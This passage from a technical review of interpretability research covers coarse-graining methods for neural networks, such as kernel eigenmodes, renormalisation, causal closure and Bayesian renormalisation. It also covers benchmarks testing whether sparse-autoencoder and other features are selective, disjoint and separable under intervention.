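*Fruit of Preterition* proposes getting discrete groups from the same kernel by turning it into a random walk that tends to move between inputs, or between weights, with similar gradients. Groups that the walk rarely leaves become the coarse variables. If there are two equal groups and the walk stays in its current group 99 per cent of the time, its second eigenvalue is 0.98, and it takes about 50 steps to lose most of its dependence on the starting group. The number of groups is determined by a gap between the eigenvalues close to 1 and the rest.

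Grouping weights this way gives tangled groups, and the post suggests this may be because a weight can belong to different circuits on different inputs. It proposes, without reporting results, grouping the inputs first and recalculating the kernel over the weights within each group. If the groups of weights then became clearer, that would indicate that averaging over contexts had caused the tangling.

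### Renormalising the modes of wide networks

A cutoff on eigenvectors needs a justification, and Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, derive one for a simplified class of networks. They use a related kernel, which describes how similar a very wide network's outputs for two inputs tend to be when its weights are random. Its eigenvectors, or modes, are patterns over the inputs. After training on P examples, the network's average prediction contains this fraction of mode k of the target:

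λ_k / (λ_k + κ/P)

Here λ_k is the mode's eigenvalue and κ is the noise level in training. In many datasets the eigenvalues follow a power law, λ_k ∝ k^−(1+α), so the network learns modes up to about

k_P = (P/κ)^(1/(1+α))

With α = 1, κ = 1, λ_k = 1/k² and 10,000 examples, k_P is 100. The network learns 99 per cent of mode 10, half of mode 100 and 1 per cent of mode 1,000. Four times as much data would double k_P. The amount of data sets a cutoff even though the eigenvalues have no gap. This partly answers the objection that renormalisation needs a justified cutoff.

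A round of renormalisation removes the highest modes and then rescales the numbering, so that the highest remaining mode takes the old maximum. In an infinitely wide network the modes don't interact, so removing some leaves the others exactly as they were. A finite width adds interactions, which Peraza Coppola and colleagues approximate by a term proportional to

[Σ_k (f_k − y_k)²]²

where f_k and y_k are the strengths of mode k in the network's output and in the target. Squaring the sum couples every mode to every other, however far apart they are in the ordering. This is the lack of locality that critics of the wider agenda worried about, and it has a cost. Physicists normally describe how a quantity grows or shrinks with a single number, its scaling dimension. That number is no longer well defined here, and the researchers replace it with what they call a scaling interval.

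Coarse-graining procedures can classify perturbations as relevant or irrelevant. With enough data, the network approaches the simpler theory without interactions, unless too much of the target lies in its fine modes.

The theory covers networks close to the infinite-width limit and doesn't establish that the same cutoff holds for a trained language model. Its modes are patterns over inputs rather than parts of a network, so it can predict which patterns a network will learn but doesn't identify which activations to change.

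### Causal states and processes that run on their own

In computational mechanics, a branch of the study of complex systems, a causal state is the set of all pasts that give the same probabilities for everything that follows. Causal states are the shortest summary of the past that loses no information about the future, and they are related to the belief states that some transformers represent.

*Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) expresses the gain as predictive information per bit of memory. If a description uses 4 bits of memory to hold 1 bit of information about the future, and merging equivalent pasts cuts the memory to 2 bits, this ratio rises from 0.25 to 0.5.

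Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, ask when a summary of a system runs on its own, as a program does regardless of what individual electrons in the computer are doing. Let X be the detailed process and Z a summary of it. They call Z informationally closed if

I(past of X; future of Z | past of Z) = 0

so that the summary's own past screens off the details from its future. They prove that this is equivalent to causal closure, which requires that the summary's past distinguish everything in the details that makes a difference to the summary's future.

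The simplest case is a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on the current one. Two chains with states a, b and c can differ only in what happens after b.

| Current state | Next is a | Next is b | Next is c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| b, in chain 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| b, in chain 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| c | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

In chain 1 we can merge a and b into a single state A. The chance of moving from A to c is 0.2 whether the detailed state is a or b, so the merged process is also a Markov chain. Setting the detailed state to a rather than b does not affect when the process reaches c.

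In chain 2, the chance of moving to c is 0.2 from a but 0.6 from b, so it depends on which state within A the chain is in. The merged process's next step also depends on its earlier states, not just its current one. Just after leaving c, the chain is equally likely to be in a or b, so the chance of returning to c is 0.40. If it stays in A for another step, it is more likely to be in a, and the chance falls to 0.33.

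A summary can also look self-contained when it isn't. Rosas and colleagues give an example with four states. States 1 and 3 lead to 1 or 2, and states 2 and 4 lead to 3 or 4, with equal probability in each case. The summary records states 1 and 2 as A, and states 3 and 4 as B. If all four states are equally likely at the start, a researcher who recorded only the letters couldn't distinguish the sequence from flips of a fair coin. But the detailed state determines the next letter with certainty, so someone who can set the state at each step controls the sequence completely.

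*Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) describes a procedure for finding groups that do work in finite systems. It starts with the distinctions a researcher wants to keep and splits groups until every state in a group has the same probability of moving into each other group. For chain 2, this would separate a from b. The paper also warns that grouping a system's full internal states by their future outputs isn't always enough. From one state, the system might flip a coin now and output the result later, while from another it might not flip the coin until later. The two states have the same future output probabilities but lead to different groups of states in the meantime.

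Rosas and colleagues apply the theory to one kind of neural network, the Hopfield network, which stores patterns and recovers them from partial or noisy versions. Each neuron is 1 or −1, and the weights are w_ij = (1/n) Σ_μ p_i^μ p_j^μ, where p^μ is a stored pattern and n is the number of neurons. The summary consists of the overlap between the current state and each pattern:

Z^μ = (1/n) Σ_i p_i^μ X_i

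The input to neuron j is then Σ_μ p_j^μ Z^μ, which depends only on the overlaps. A network of 1,000 neurons with five stored patterns has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, but the five overlaps determine the probabilities for its next state. Any intervention that preserves the overlaps therefore leaves those probabilities unchanged. This proves that the discarded details don't matter, which none of the kernel experiments does. The proof depends on having a formula for the weights in terms of the stored patterns, and nobody has such a formula for a trained language model.

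Closure doesn't guarantee that a summary is interesting, since pure noise in part of a system is also closed. Good summaries are also hard to find, because most ways of merging a Markov chain's states fail and the number of ways grows from 52 for five states to 115,975 for ten. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that their theory is difficult to apply to data from large systems, and their examples don't include a language model. Closure guarantees the results of interventions only when researchers observe the whole system, which is easier in a neural network than in a brain or an economy because they can record every activation.

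We can also ask whether a coarse-grained description of training is closed, meaning that the quantities it tracks are enough to predict how they will change. Suppose a model's output is (w₁ + w₂)x. Gradient descent changes both weights equally, so we can predict how their sum will change without knowing either weight. If the output is w₁w₂x instead, the product changes at a rate proportional to w₁² + w₂², which the product alone doesn't determine. *Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training* (2026) gives a theorem on when a closed description exists, and suggests approximate descriptions for networks that have no exact one.

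### Bayesian renormalisation

Learning narrows down the plausible values of a model's parameters. Berman, Klinger and Stapleton (2023), in *Bayesian Renormalization*, coarse-grain a model by reversing this process. As *Bayesian RG Flow in Neural Network Field Theories* (2024) describes it, the procedure starts with the narrow range of parameters left after training and widens it step by step, discarding information in an order set by the Fisher information matrix F. For a small change δ in the parameters, this matrix gives the approximate divergence between the old and new predictions:

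KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

Suppose F has the values 100 and 0.01 for two parameters and zeros elsewhere. Changing the first parameter by 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.5, which an observer could detect after about two observations. The same change to the second gives a divergence of 0.00005, which would take about 20,000 observations to detect. A description for an observer with 100 observations can therefore leave the second parameter's exact value unspecified. The method uses distinguishability instead of distance as its scale, so it doesn't need to define which parts of a network are close together.

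The Fisher matrix and the tangent kernel are built from the same gradients. Let J be the matrix of these gradients, with a row for each output and a column for each weight. The kernel is JJᵀ, and for a network trained on squared error, the Fisher matrix is proportional to JᵀJ, so the two have the same non-zero eigenvalues up to a constant factor. The kernel's eigenvectors give scores for inputs, and the Fisher matrix's eigenvectors give directions in weight space that a researcher could try to remove.

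Berman and colleagues applied their scheme to a neural network much simpler than a language model and found that it ordered the parameters by how much information they carried. The ranking describes the effects of small changes, but an ablation can be a large change. In the example, changing the second parameter by 10 would have as much effect as changing the first by 0.1, even if the approximation held for changes that large. A low Fisher value therefore doesn't show that we can delete a parameter safely.

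### Sparse autoencoders with a hierarchical prior

Bayesian methods can also coarse-grain activations instead of weights. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) shows that sparse coding, the search that an SAE's encoder approximates, amounts to finding the most probable code under certain assumptions. Suppose that an activation x equals Dz plus normally distributed noise of variance σ², where D holds the dictionary's directions. Suppose also that large latent values are exponentially rare, with a typical size of b. The most probable code then minimises

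‖x − Dz‖² + (2σ²/b)‖z‖₁

which is the familiar SAE loss. Writing it this way exposes the assumption that each latent is active independently of the others.

Real features often form hierarchies, so a prior that treats latents as independent assigns the wrong probabilities to codes. Suppose 10 per cent of words start with S and "short" makes up 1 per cent of all words, with one latent for each feature. If the latents were independent, the probability that both are active would be 0.001, compared with 0.009 for the "short" latent alone. An independent prior therefore favours an SAE that switches off the general latent whenever the specific one is active, as happens in absorption. A hierarchical prior would allow "short" only among words that start with S, so the probability would be 0.01 for both latents being active and zero for "short" alone.

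Two designs build a hierarchy into the SAE. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) chooses latents one at a time. It finds the direction that best matches the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the search on the remainder, much as the small recurrent networks decode their onion representations. The remainder is always perpendicular to the direction just used, so each step adds something the previous one couldn't represent. Directions at different levels end up nearly perpendicular, while those within a level can overlap.

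*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) gives each top-level latent its own set of low-level latents. In one example, the word "Bayesian" activates a top-level latent that also responds to "Jacobian", "Dirichlet" and "variational". One of its low-level latents responds to words such as "oscillatory" and "trigonometric". Other top-level latents active on "Bayesian" respond most to fragments with no obvious connection, such as "hli" and "roso".

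Such examples show which words activate a latent, but not whether a model's output would stay the same if we kept the top level and replaced the low-level details. A hierarchical prior doesn't show this either because, like the ordinary SAE loss, it doesn't depend on the later layers.

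## Measuring whether features are separable

In a large network, there are too many possible concepts and interventions to check the five definitions of separability exactly. Researchers instead test a sample of concepts and interventions and combine the results into a score, which depends on both the sample and the scoring method.

### Four known concepts

The tests that need the least compute only measure how latents vary with labelled concepts. Mueller and colleagues ran both observational and interventional tests on the same latents, and their results show how well the observational tests predict the interventional ones.

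A random grammar generated 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences. Each sentence has a known voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). Positive science sentences were oversampled until those two values had a chosen correlation, to test whether correlated concepts confuse a featurizer.

They used these sentences to train several featurizers for Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B. These included ReLU SAEs, Top-K SAEs, and sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from differences between pairs of texts. They compared the featurizers with probes trained with labels, unmodified activations, and public SAEs trained on ordinary text.

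The first score is the mean correlation coefficient. For each concept value z_j, the researchers find the latent f̂_j that correlates with it most in the training data. They then average these correlations on test sentences in which the concepts vary independently:

MCC = (1/n) Σ_j ρ(f̂_j, z_j)

Probes scored far above SAEs until the correlation in the training data reached about 0.9. Top-K SAEs and sparse shift autoencoders were generally the best of the unsupervised methods.

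A low MCC can mean that latents mix concepts or that each concept is spread over several latents. To tell these apart, Mueller and colleagues measured how important each latent i is for predicting each concept j, and calculated

disentanglement of latent i: D_i = 1 + Σ_j P_ij log P_ij

completeness of concept j: C_j = 1 + Σ_i R_ij log R_ij

P_ij is the share of latent i's importance that goes to concept j, and R_ij is the share of concept j's importance that comes from latent i. With a suitable base for the logarithms, disentanglement and completeness both run from 0 to 1. Suppose the two concepts are tense and voice, and two of the four latents predict only tense while the other two predict only voice. Every latent has a disentanglement of 1, but each concept depends equally on two of the four latents, so its completeness is 0.5.

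The SAEs showed the same pattern of high disentanglement and low completeness. A classifier usually needed about ten latents before its accuracy levelled off. Simple classifiers could also recover all the concepts from the code. By these measures, most latents seemed to concern a single concept, and the main problem was feature splitting.

### Steering the same latents

Mueller and colleagues then set the best-correlated latent for each concept value to five times its highest value in the training data, added back the SAE's reconstruction error, and ran the rest of the model. A probe on the final layer measured the change in the log-odds of every concept value. If S_ij is the change in value j when they steer the latent for value i, the scores are

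selectivity of latent i = |S_ii| / Σ_j |S_ij|

independence of concept i = |S_ii| / Σ_j |S_ji|

where j runs over the values of other concepts. Suppose the changes are as follows.

| Latent steered | Past tense | Positive | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Positive | 6 | 9 | 1 |
| Science | 2 | 1 | 8 |

The past-tense latent has a selectivity of 4/(2 + 3) = 0.8. Past tense has an independence of 4/(6 + 2) = 0.5, because the other two latents also change it.

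The next table gives the average scores for SAEs trained on data with a weak (0.1) or strong (0.9) correlation between science and positive sentiment.

| SAE and correlation | Pythia: independence | Pythia: selectivity | Gemma: independence | Gemma: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ReLU, 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Top-K, 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
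| Top-K, 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Sparse shift, 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Sparse shift, 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

The scores depend on how many other values the researchers measure. For a sentiment latent, they measure eight values of other concepts, so a latent that changed everything equally would score 0.125. At a selectivity of 0.3, the average unrelated value changes about 42 per cent as much as the target, and at 0.84 about 15 per cent. Latents that seemed to concern one concept therefore often changed several. Some were much more selective than average, scoring up to 1.29.

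Correlated training data can't be the main cause, since the scores for Gemma were mostly higher when the correlation was strong. The ReLU SAEs may have done badly because they were hardly sparse, with roughly half of their latents active at a time. Top-K SAEs were far sparser and did better than the ReLU SAEs in every comparison.

Earlier work had found that the latents that detect a concept are rarely the ones that control it, so choosing latents by correlation could also have been at fault. To check this, Mueller and colleagues repeated the experiment with latents chosen by gradients. The effects were larger, but selectivity and independence were slightly lower.

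When they steered two latents together, however, the R² between the actual changes and the sums of the separate changes was at least 0.98 in every case. The latents were nearly disjoint but not selective. A researcher could therefore predict the result of steering two together but couldn't change one concept by itself.

If effects are predictable in this way and also grow in proportion to steering strength, a researcher can use a second latent to cancel a side effect, but only if someone has measured it. In the first table, raising the past-tense latent also raises science by 3. Lowering the science latent by three eighths of its full strength would remove that change and still leave past tense 3.25 higher.

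The near-perfect fit is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose one latent changes a concept by 10, another changes it by 0.5, and both together change it by 10.2. Adding the separate effects predicts 10.5, which is off by 0.3. That error hardly lowers an R² dominated by the larger effect, but it is more than half of the smaller effect. For sparse shift autoencoders, additivity also follows from the set-up. Mueller and colleagues trained them on the final layer, which is also the layer the probe reads, so there is no nonlinear computation between the edit and the measurement. In all these experiments, the probe measures what can be read from the final layer rather than what the model writes.

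### Supervised dictionaries on a known circuit

Without labels, it is hard to tell whether an edit works poorly because the dictionary is poor or because the network has no clean feature to find. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) addressed this by first using labels to build a good dictionary. It used the task in which GPT-2 Small completes a sentence about Mary and John with "Mary", the name that isn't repeated.

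Three attributes describe each prompt: the name that should come next, the repeated name, and which of the two appears first. For each value v of an attribute, the supervised feature is

u_v = (average activation when the attribute is v) − (overall average activation)

The overall average plus three such features approximates any activation in the circuit. To change the name Mary to Anna in an activation, one subtracts the feature for Mary and adds the feature for Anna. Makelov and colleagues compared the model's answer after this edit with its answer after they copied in the real activation from a prompt about Anna. The two answers matched more than 80 per cent of the time. One can therefore edit the activations cleanly, and an SAE whose features don't allow such edits has missed something.

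For the SAEs, an algorithm chose which latents to remove or add on each prompt to bring the activation as close as possible to the target. This test is generous to the SAEs, because it allows different latents for every prompt and doesn't require anyone to understand them. With SAEs trained on prompts from this task, editing up to six latents could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the correct name. SAEs trained on general web text often required edits to 32 or more latents. Those edits sometimes replaced nearly everything the SAE had reconstructed, which is little different from swapping the whole activation.

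Makelov and colleagues also trained SAEs on the task's prompts with the decoder frozen at random directions. These did much worse than ordinary SAEs trained on the same prompts, so the test can detect learning. But the frozen-decoder SAEs did about as well as the SAEs trained on web text.

In one systematic failure, the SAEs learned many latents for the correct name and few for the repeated one, at a point in the circuit where both names affect the answer about equally. The supervised feature vectors for the correct name were only slightly longer than those for the repeated name. A reconstruction-based loss gives more weight to longer vectors, even when later layers depend just as much on the shorter ones.

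These results come from one task in a small model, and Makelov and colleagues didn't tune the SAEs exhaustively. The test was also uninformative for most edits of the repeated name, because the model often gave the right answer without any change to the activation. The larger limitation is that building a supervised dictionary requires knowing the right attributes, and nobody knows them for most of what a model does.

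### Benchmarks that intervene

RAVEL, a 2024 benchmark, tests selectivity on facts about entities, with edits like the earlier swap between Paris and Tokyo. According to *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), researchers train a mask that selects which latents to copy. The cause score measures how often the intended attribute changes, and the isolation score measures how often the other attributes stay the same. The final score is the average of the two.

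RAVEL averages a cause score and an isolation score. If both run from 0 to 1, an edit that does nothing gets 0 for cause and 1 for isolation, and an edit that replaces everything gets the reverse. Both edits average 0.5, so a middling RAVEL score is hard to interpret without its two parts. The mask that selects latents also uses labels, so a high score doesn't show that any single latent has isolated the attribute.

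*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) extended such tests to other tasks, including arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. One part of the benchmark compares featurizers, which are methods for turning an activation into features. Researchers choose the features that should hold a variable of a simpler causal model, replace their values with those from a run on another input, and check whether the output changes as the causal model predicts. Distributed alignment search, which uses labelled examples to learn a rotation of the activation, did best. SAE latents did no better than the activation's ordinary coordinates.

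*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team made significant gains with low-dimensional and nonlinear featurizers in a competition based on MIB. Nonlinear maps need caution because Sutter and colleagues showed that a flexible enough map can match a network to almost any algorithm. MIB offers some protection in the task about Mary and John, because its private test set uses names that don't appear in the training data, and Sutter and colleagues' learned map failed on new names. But a correct answer on such a test is evidence only about the chosen variable, not about other concepts the edit might change.

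*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a method can make a model write about a given concept. It uses 500 concepts from published descriptions of SAE latents for Gemma 2 2B and 9B. A language model wrote examples containing each concept for the methods that need labels. Another language model rated each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 separately for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single rating of 0 makes the overall score 0.

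The table compares steering with detection, the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

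SAEs did badly, and choosing latents with labelled examples greatly improved detection but not steering. Linear probes were among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. Mueller and colleagues similarly found, for selectivity, that good observational scores don't predict what an intervention will do.

Wu and colleagues attribute some of the SAEs' poor performance to the descriptions, which a language model wrote and often mention particular words rather than broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this by describing latents with the tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. They kept up to 50 of the best matches between latents and tags for each website. On several websites, steering these latents in Gemma 2 9B scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, but below prompting.

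Selecting latents partly by their effect on the output made only a modest difference, so an accurate description was often enough to find a latent that controlled its concept. The comparison with LoRA isn't direct, because Wu and colleagues measured LoRA on a different list of concepts. Prompting also scored higher with the new tags, which suggests that they were easier. The results include only the best matches, so they show that some latents steer well but don't establish that most do.

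AxBench also provides little evidence about selectivity. Its ratings for fluency and instruction-following penalise general damage to the answer, but an answer could take on an unrelated tone or topic and still get full marks.

### Many scores for the same SAE

Karvonen and colleagues applied eight measures to more than 200 SAEs of seven types. Some measures are familiar, such as reconstruction, absorption and RAVEL. They designed others to test whether a few latents contain all of a concept. Steering can't establish this, because a large change to a few latents may alter the output even when the concept is spread over many. Ablation is a stricter test, because it removes the concept only if the researchers have found every latent that carries it.

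One such test involves training a classifier for each of several classes and ablating the latents most relevant to one class. If the concepts are separate, only that class's classifier should get worse. Another test adapts Marks and colleagues' method for reducing a profession classifier's reliance on gender.

SAEs that reconstructed activations better did not reliably score better on these tests. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations slightly less well than the best alternatives but did best on five of the eight measures at typical sparsity levels. For most other SAE types, enlarging the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction and made single latents easier to describe, but made concepts harder to remove cleanly. Removing more latents at once didn't fix this, which suggests that splitting or absorption is responsible.

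The best level of sparsity also depended on the measure. On RAVEL and the test with several classes, SAEs did best with more than 400 active latents per token, compared with the 20 to 200 that researchers usually use. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a tight limit on active latents forces several concepts into one latent, as in the "red triangle" example.

Like all probe-based tests, the two ablation tests measure how the edit affects classifiers trained by the researchers. This avoids running the rest of the model, but it does not show what the model does with the edited activation. Some rankings also depended on the model. Matryoshka SAEs had an advantage at removing gender bias in Gemma but not in Pythia 160M.

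### Known answers, stability and description length

Tests on artificial data with known factors can reveal that a method has failed even when its reconstruction is good, as they did for several types of SAE. Success on these tests is harder to interpret, because the data often suit the method being tested.

A related approach is to train a network to carry out a known computation. MIB includes one for the task about Mary and John, and uses it to test methods that estimate the importance of each connection. One version estimates the effect of replacing a connection's value with its average, and another the effect of replacing it with its value on an altered prompt. In results listed by Arad and colleagues, the average version identified the true connections slightly better, scoring 0.78 against 0.73. But when researchers kept only the connections each version ranked highest in GPT-2, the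 average version's distance from the full model's behaviour was 0.29 and the other's was 0.03, where 0 is ideal. This second test favours the altered-prompt version because it also replaced values with those from altered prompts, but even so, the version that did better on the network with a known answer did worse on a real one.

Testing whether features stay the same across seeds and dictionary sizes requires no labels or known answers. SAE latents often fail this test, and the pieces found by VPD pass it for dictionary size but largely fail it for seeds. Instability is good evidence that a single run hasn't found a unique answer, but runs may agree only because they share the same loss.

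Description length, the total number of bits, which Fel and colleagues used to compare block sizes, also works without labels. Unlike the number of active latents, it doesn't automatically favour combined features. Suppose 100 colours and 100 shapes are all equally common and independent. A dictionary with one latent per combination needs one active latent per input, while a dictionary with separate latents for colours and shapes needs two. But naming one of 10,000 combinations takes log₂ 10,000 = 13.3 bits, and naming a colour and a shape separately takes the same number, 2 × log₂ 100. The dictionary with separate latents has a shorter description length because it stores 200 directions instead of 10,000. If each direction takes 16,000 bits and the data contain a billion activations, this saves about 0.16 bits per activation.

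The result changes when features depend on each other, because coding them separately then takes more bits on average than coding them together. The average difference is their total correlation. If most triangles are red, combined latents can give the shorter description even when the network uses colour and shape separately. Description length therefore measures something close to statistical independence, and a short description doesn't guarantee that the latents have selective or disjoint effects.

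### When interventions mislead

As Jørgensen and Hansen point out, a unit's apparent meaning can depend on the dataset used to study it, and a successful intervention is evidence that the meaning isn't an accident of the data. But an intervention can put the network into a state it never reaches by itself, and we may learn little about its normal computation from how it behaves there.

Strong steering is the most obvious example of an intervention that can itself cause side effects. Mueller and colleagues set latents to five times their highest normal value when they measured selectivity, so some of the side effects may come from the size of the intervention. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as a form of controlled damage, and in AxBench, stronger steering always made models worse at following instructions.

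Copying values from a run on another input is safer. MIB uses this method because it sets each component only to a value that it really takes. When researchers copy only part of an activation, however, they can still create a combination that never occurs. Suppose a network stores an input x as

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 2h₂ + h₃

The network computes its output from the third coordinate of the activation. The first coordinate has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is always zero. When x = 1, the activation is (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. When x = 3, the activation is (3, 0, 3) and the output is 3.

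Now suppose a researcher believes that the direction (1, 1, 0) represents x, and copies the component along it from the second run into the first. This adds 1 to each of the first two coordinates, which gives (2, 1, 1) and an output of 2 + 1 = 3. The edit has exactly the predicted effect, although the direction doesn't include the third coordinate, which is the one the network uses. The first coordinate tracks x but doesn't affect the output, and the edit uses it to activate a dormant pathway through the second. Copying either of these two coordinates by itself would leave the output at 1 and reveal the mistake.

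Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this problem in 2023 and called it an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied that some intuitive and desirable explanations also count as illusions under that definition. They attributed the examples found in practice to how the subspaces were trained and evaluated.

A dormant pathway may be acceptable to someone who only wants to change the output, as long as the edit keeps working on new inputs, but it will mislead someone who wants to know how the network computes its answer. Testing the parts of a direction separately, checking that the edited activation resembles real ones, and ablating the whole subspace all help detect the problem. For example, the supposed carry feature in Llama passed a copying test, but the model could add almost as well without it.

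### Tests by method and definition

The table shows which definitions researchers have tested for each family of methods. A dash means that no study named so far tested the definition directly.

| Method family | Statistical independence | Selectivity | Disjointness | Any-combination ablatability | Screening off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | – | Tested: low for many single latents, better for Matryoshka SAEs | Tested: pairs of latents have nearly additive effects | – | Partly tested: models predict less well from the reconstruction alone |
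| Subspaces and blocks | Tested in toy networks | Partly tested: two subspaces had separate effects on one choice | – | – | Partly tested: a plane was enough to determine the day of the week |
| Features learned from output effects or pairs | – | Tested: often low for sparse shift autoencoders | Tested only for sparse shift autoencoders, where the set-up ensures additivity | – | Partly tested: the code alone preserves most of the model's predictions |
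| Weight decomposition | – | Tested: one hand edit worked, but VPD did no better than random deletion in an outside test | – | Tested: roughly holds for random ablations, fails under a long adversarial search | – |
| Coarse-graining | – | – | – | – | Proved for Hopfield networks, untested in language models |
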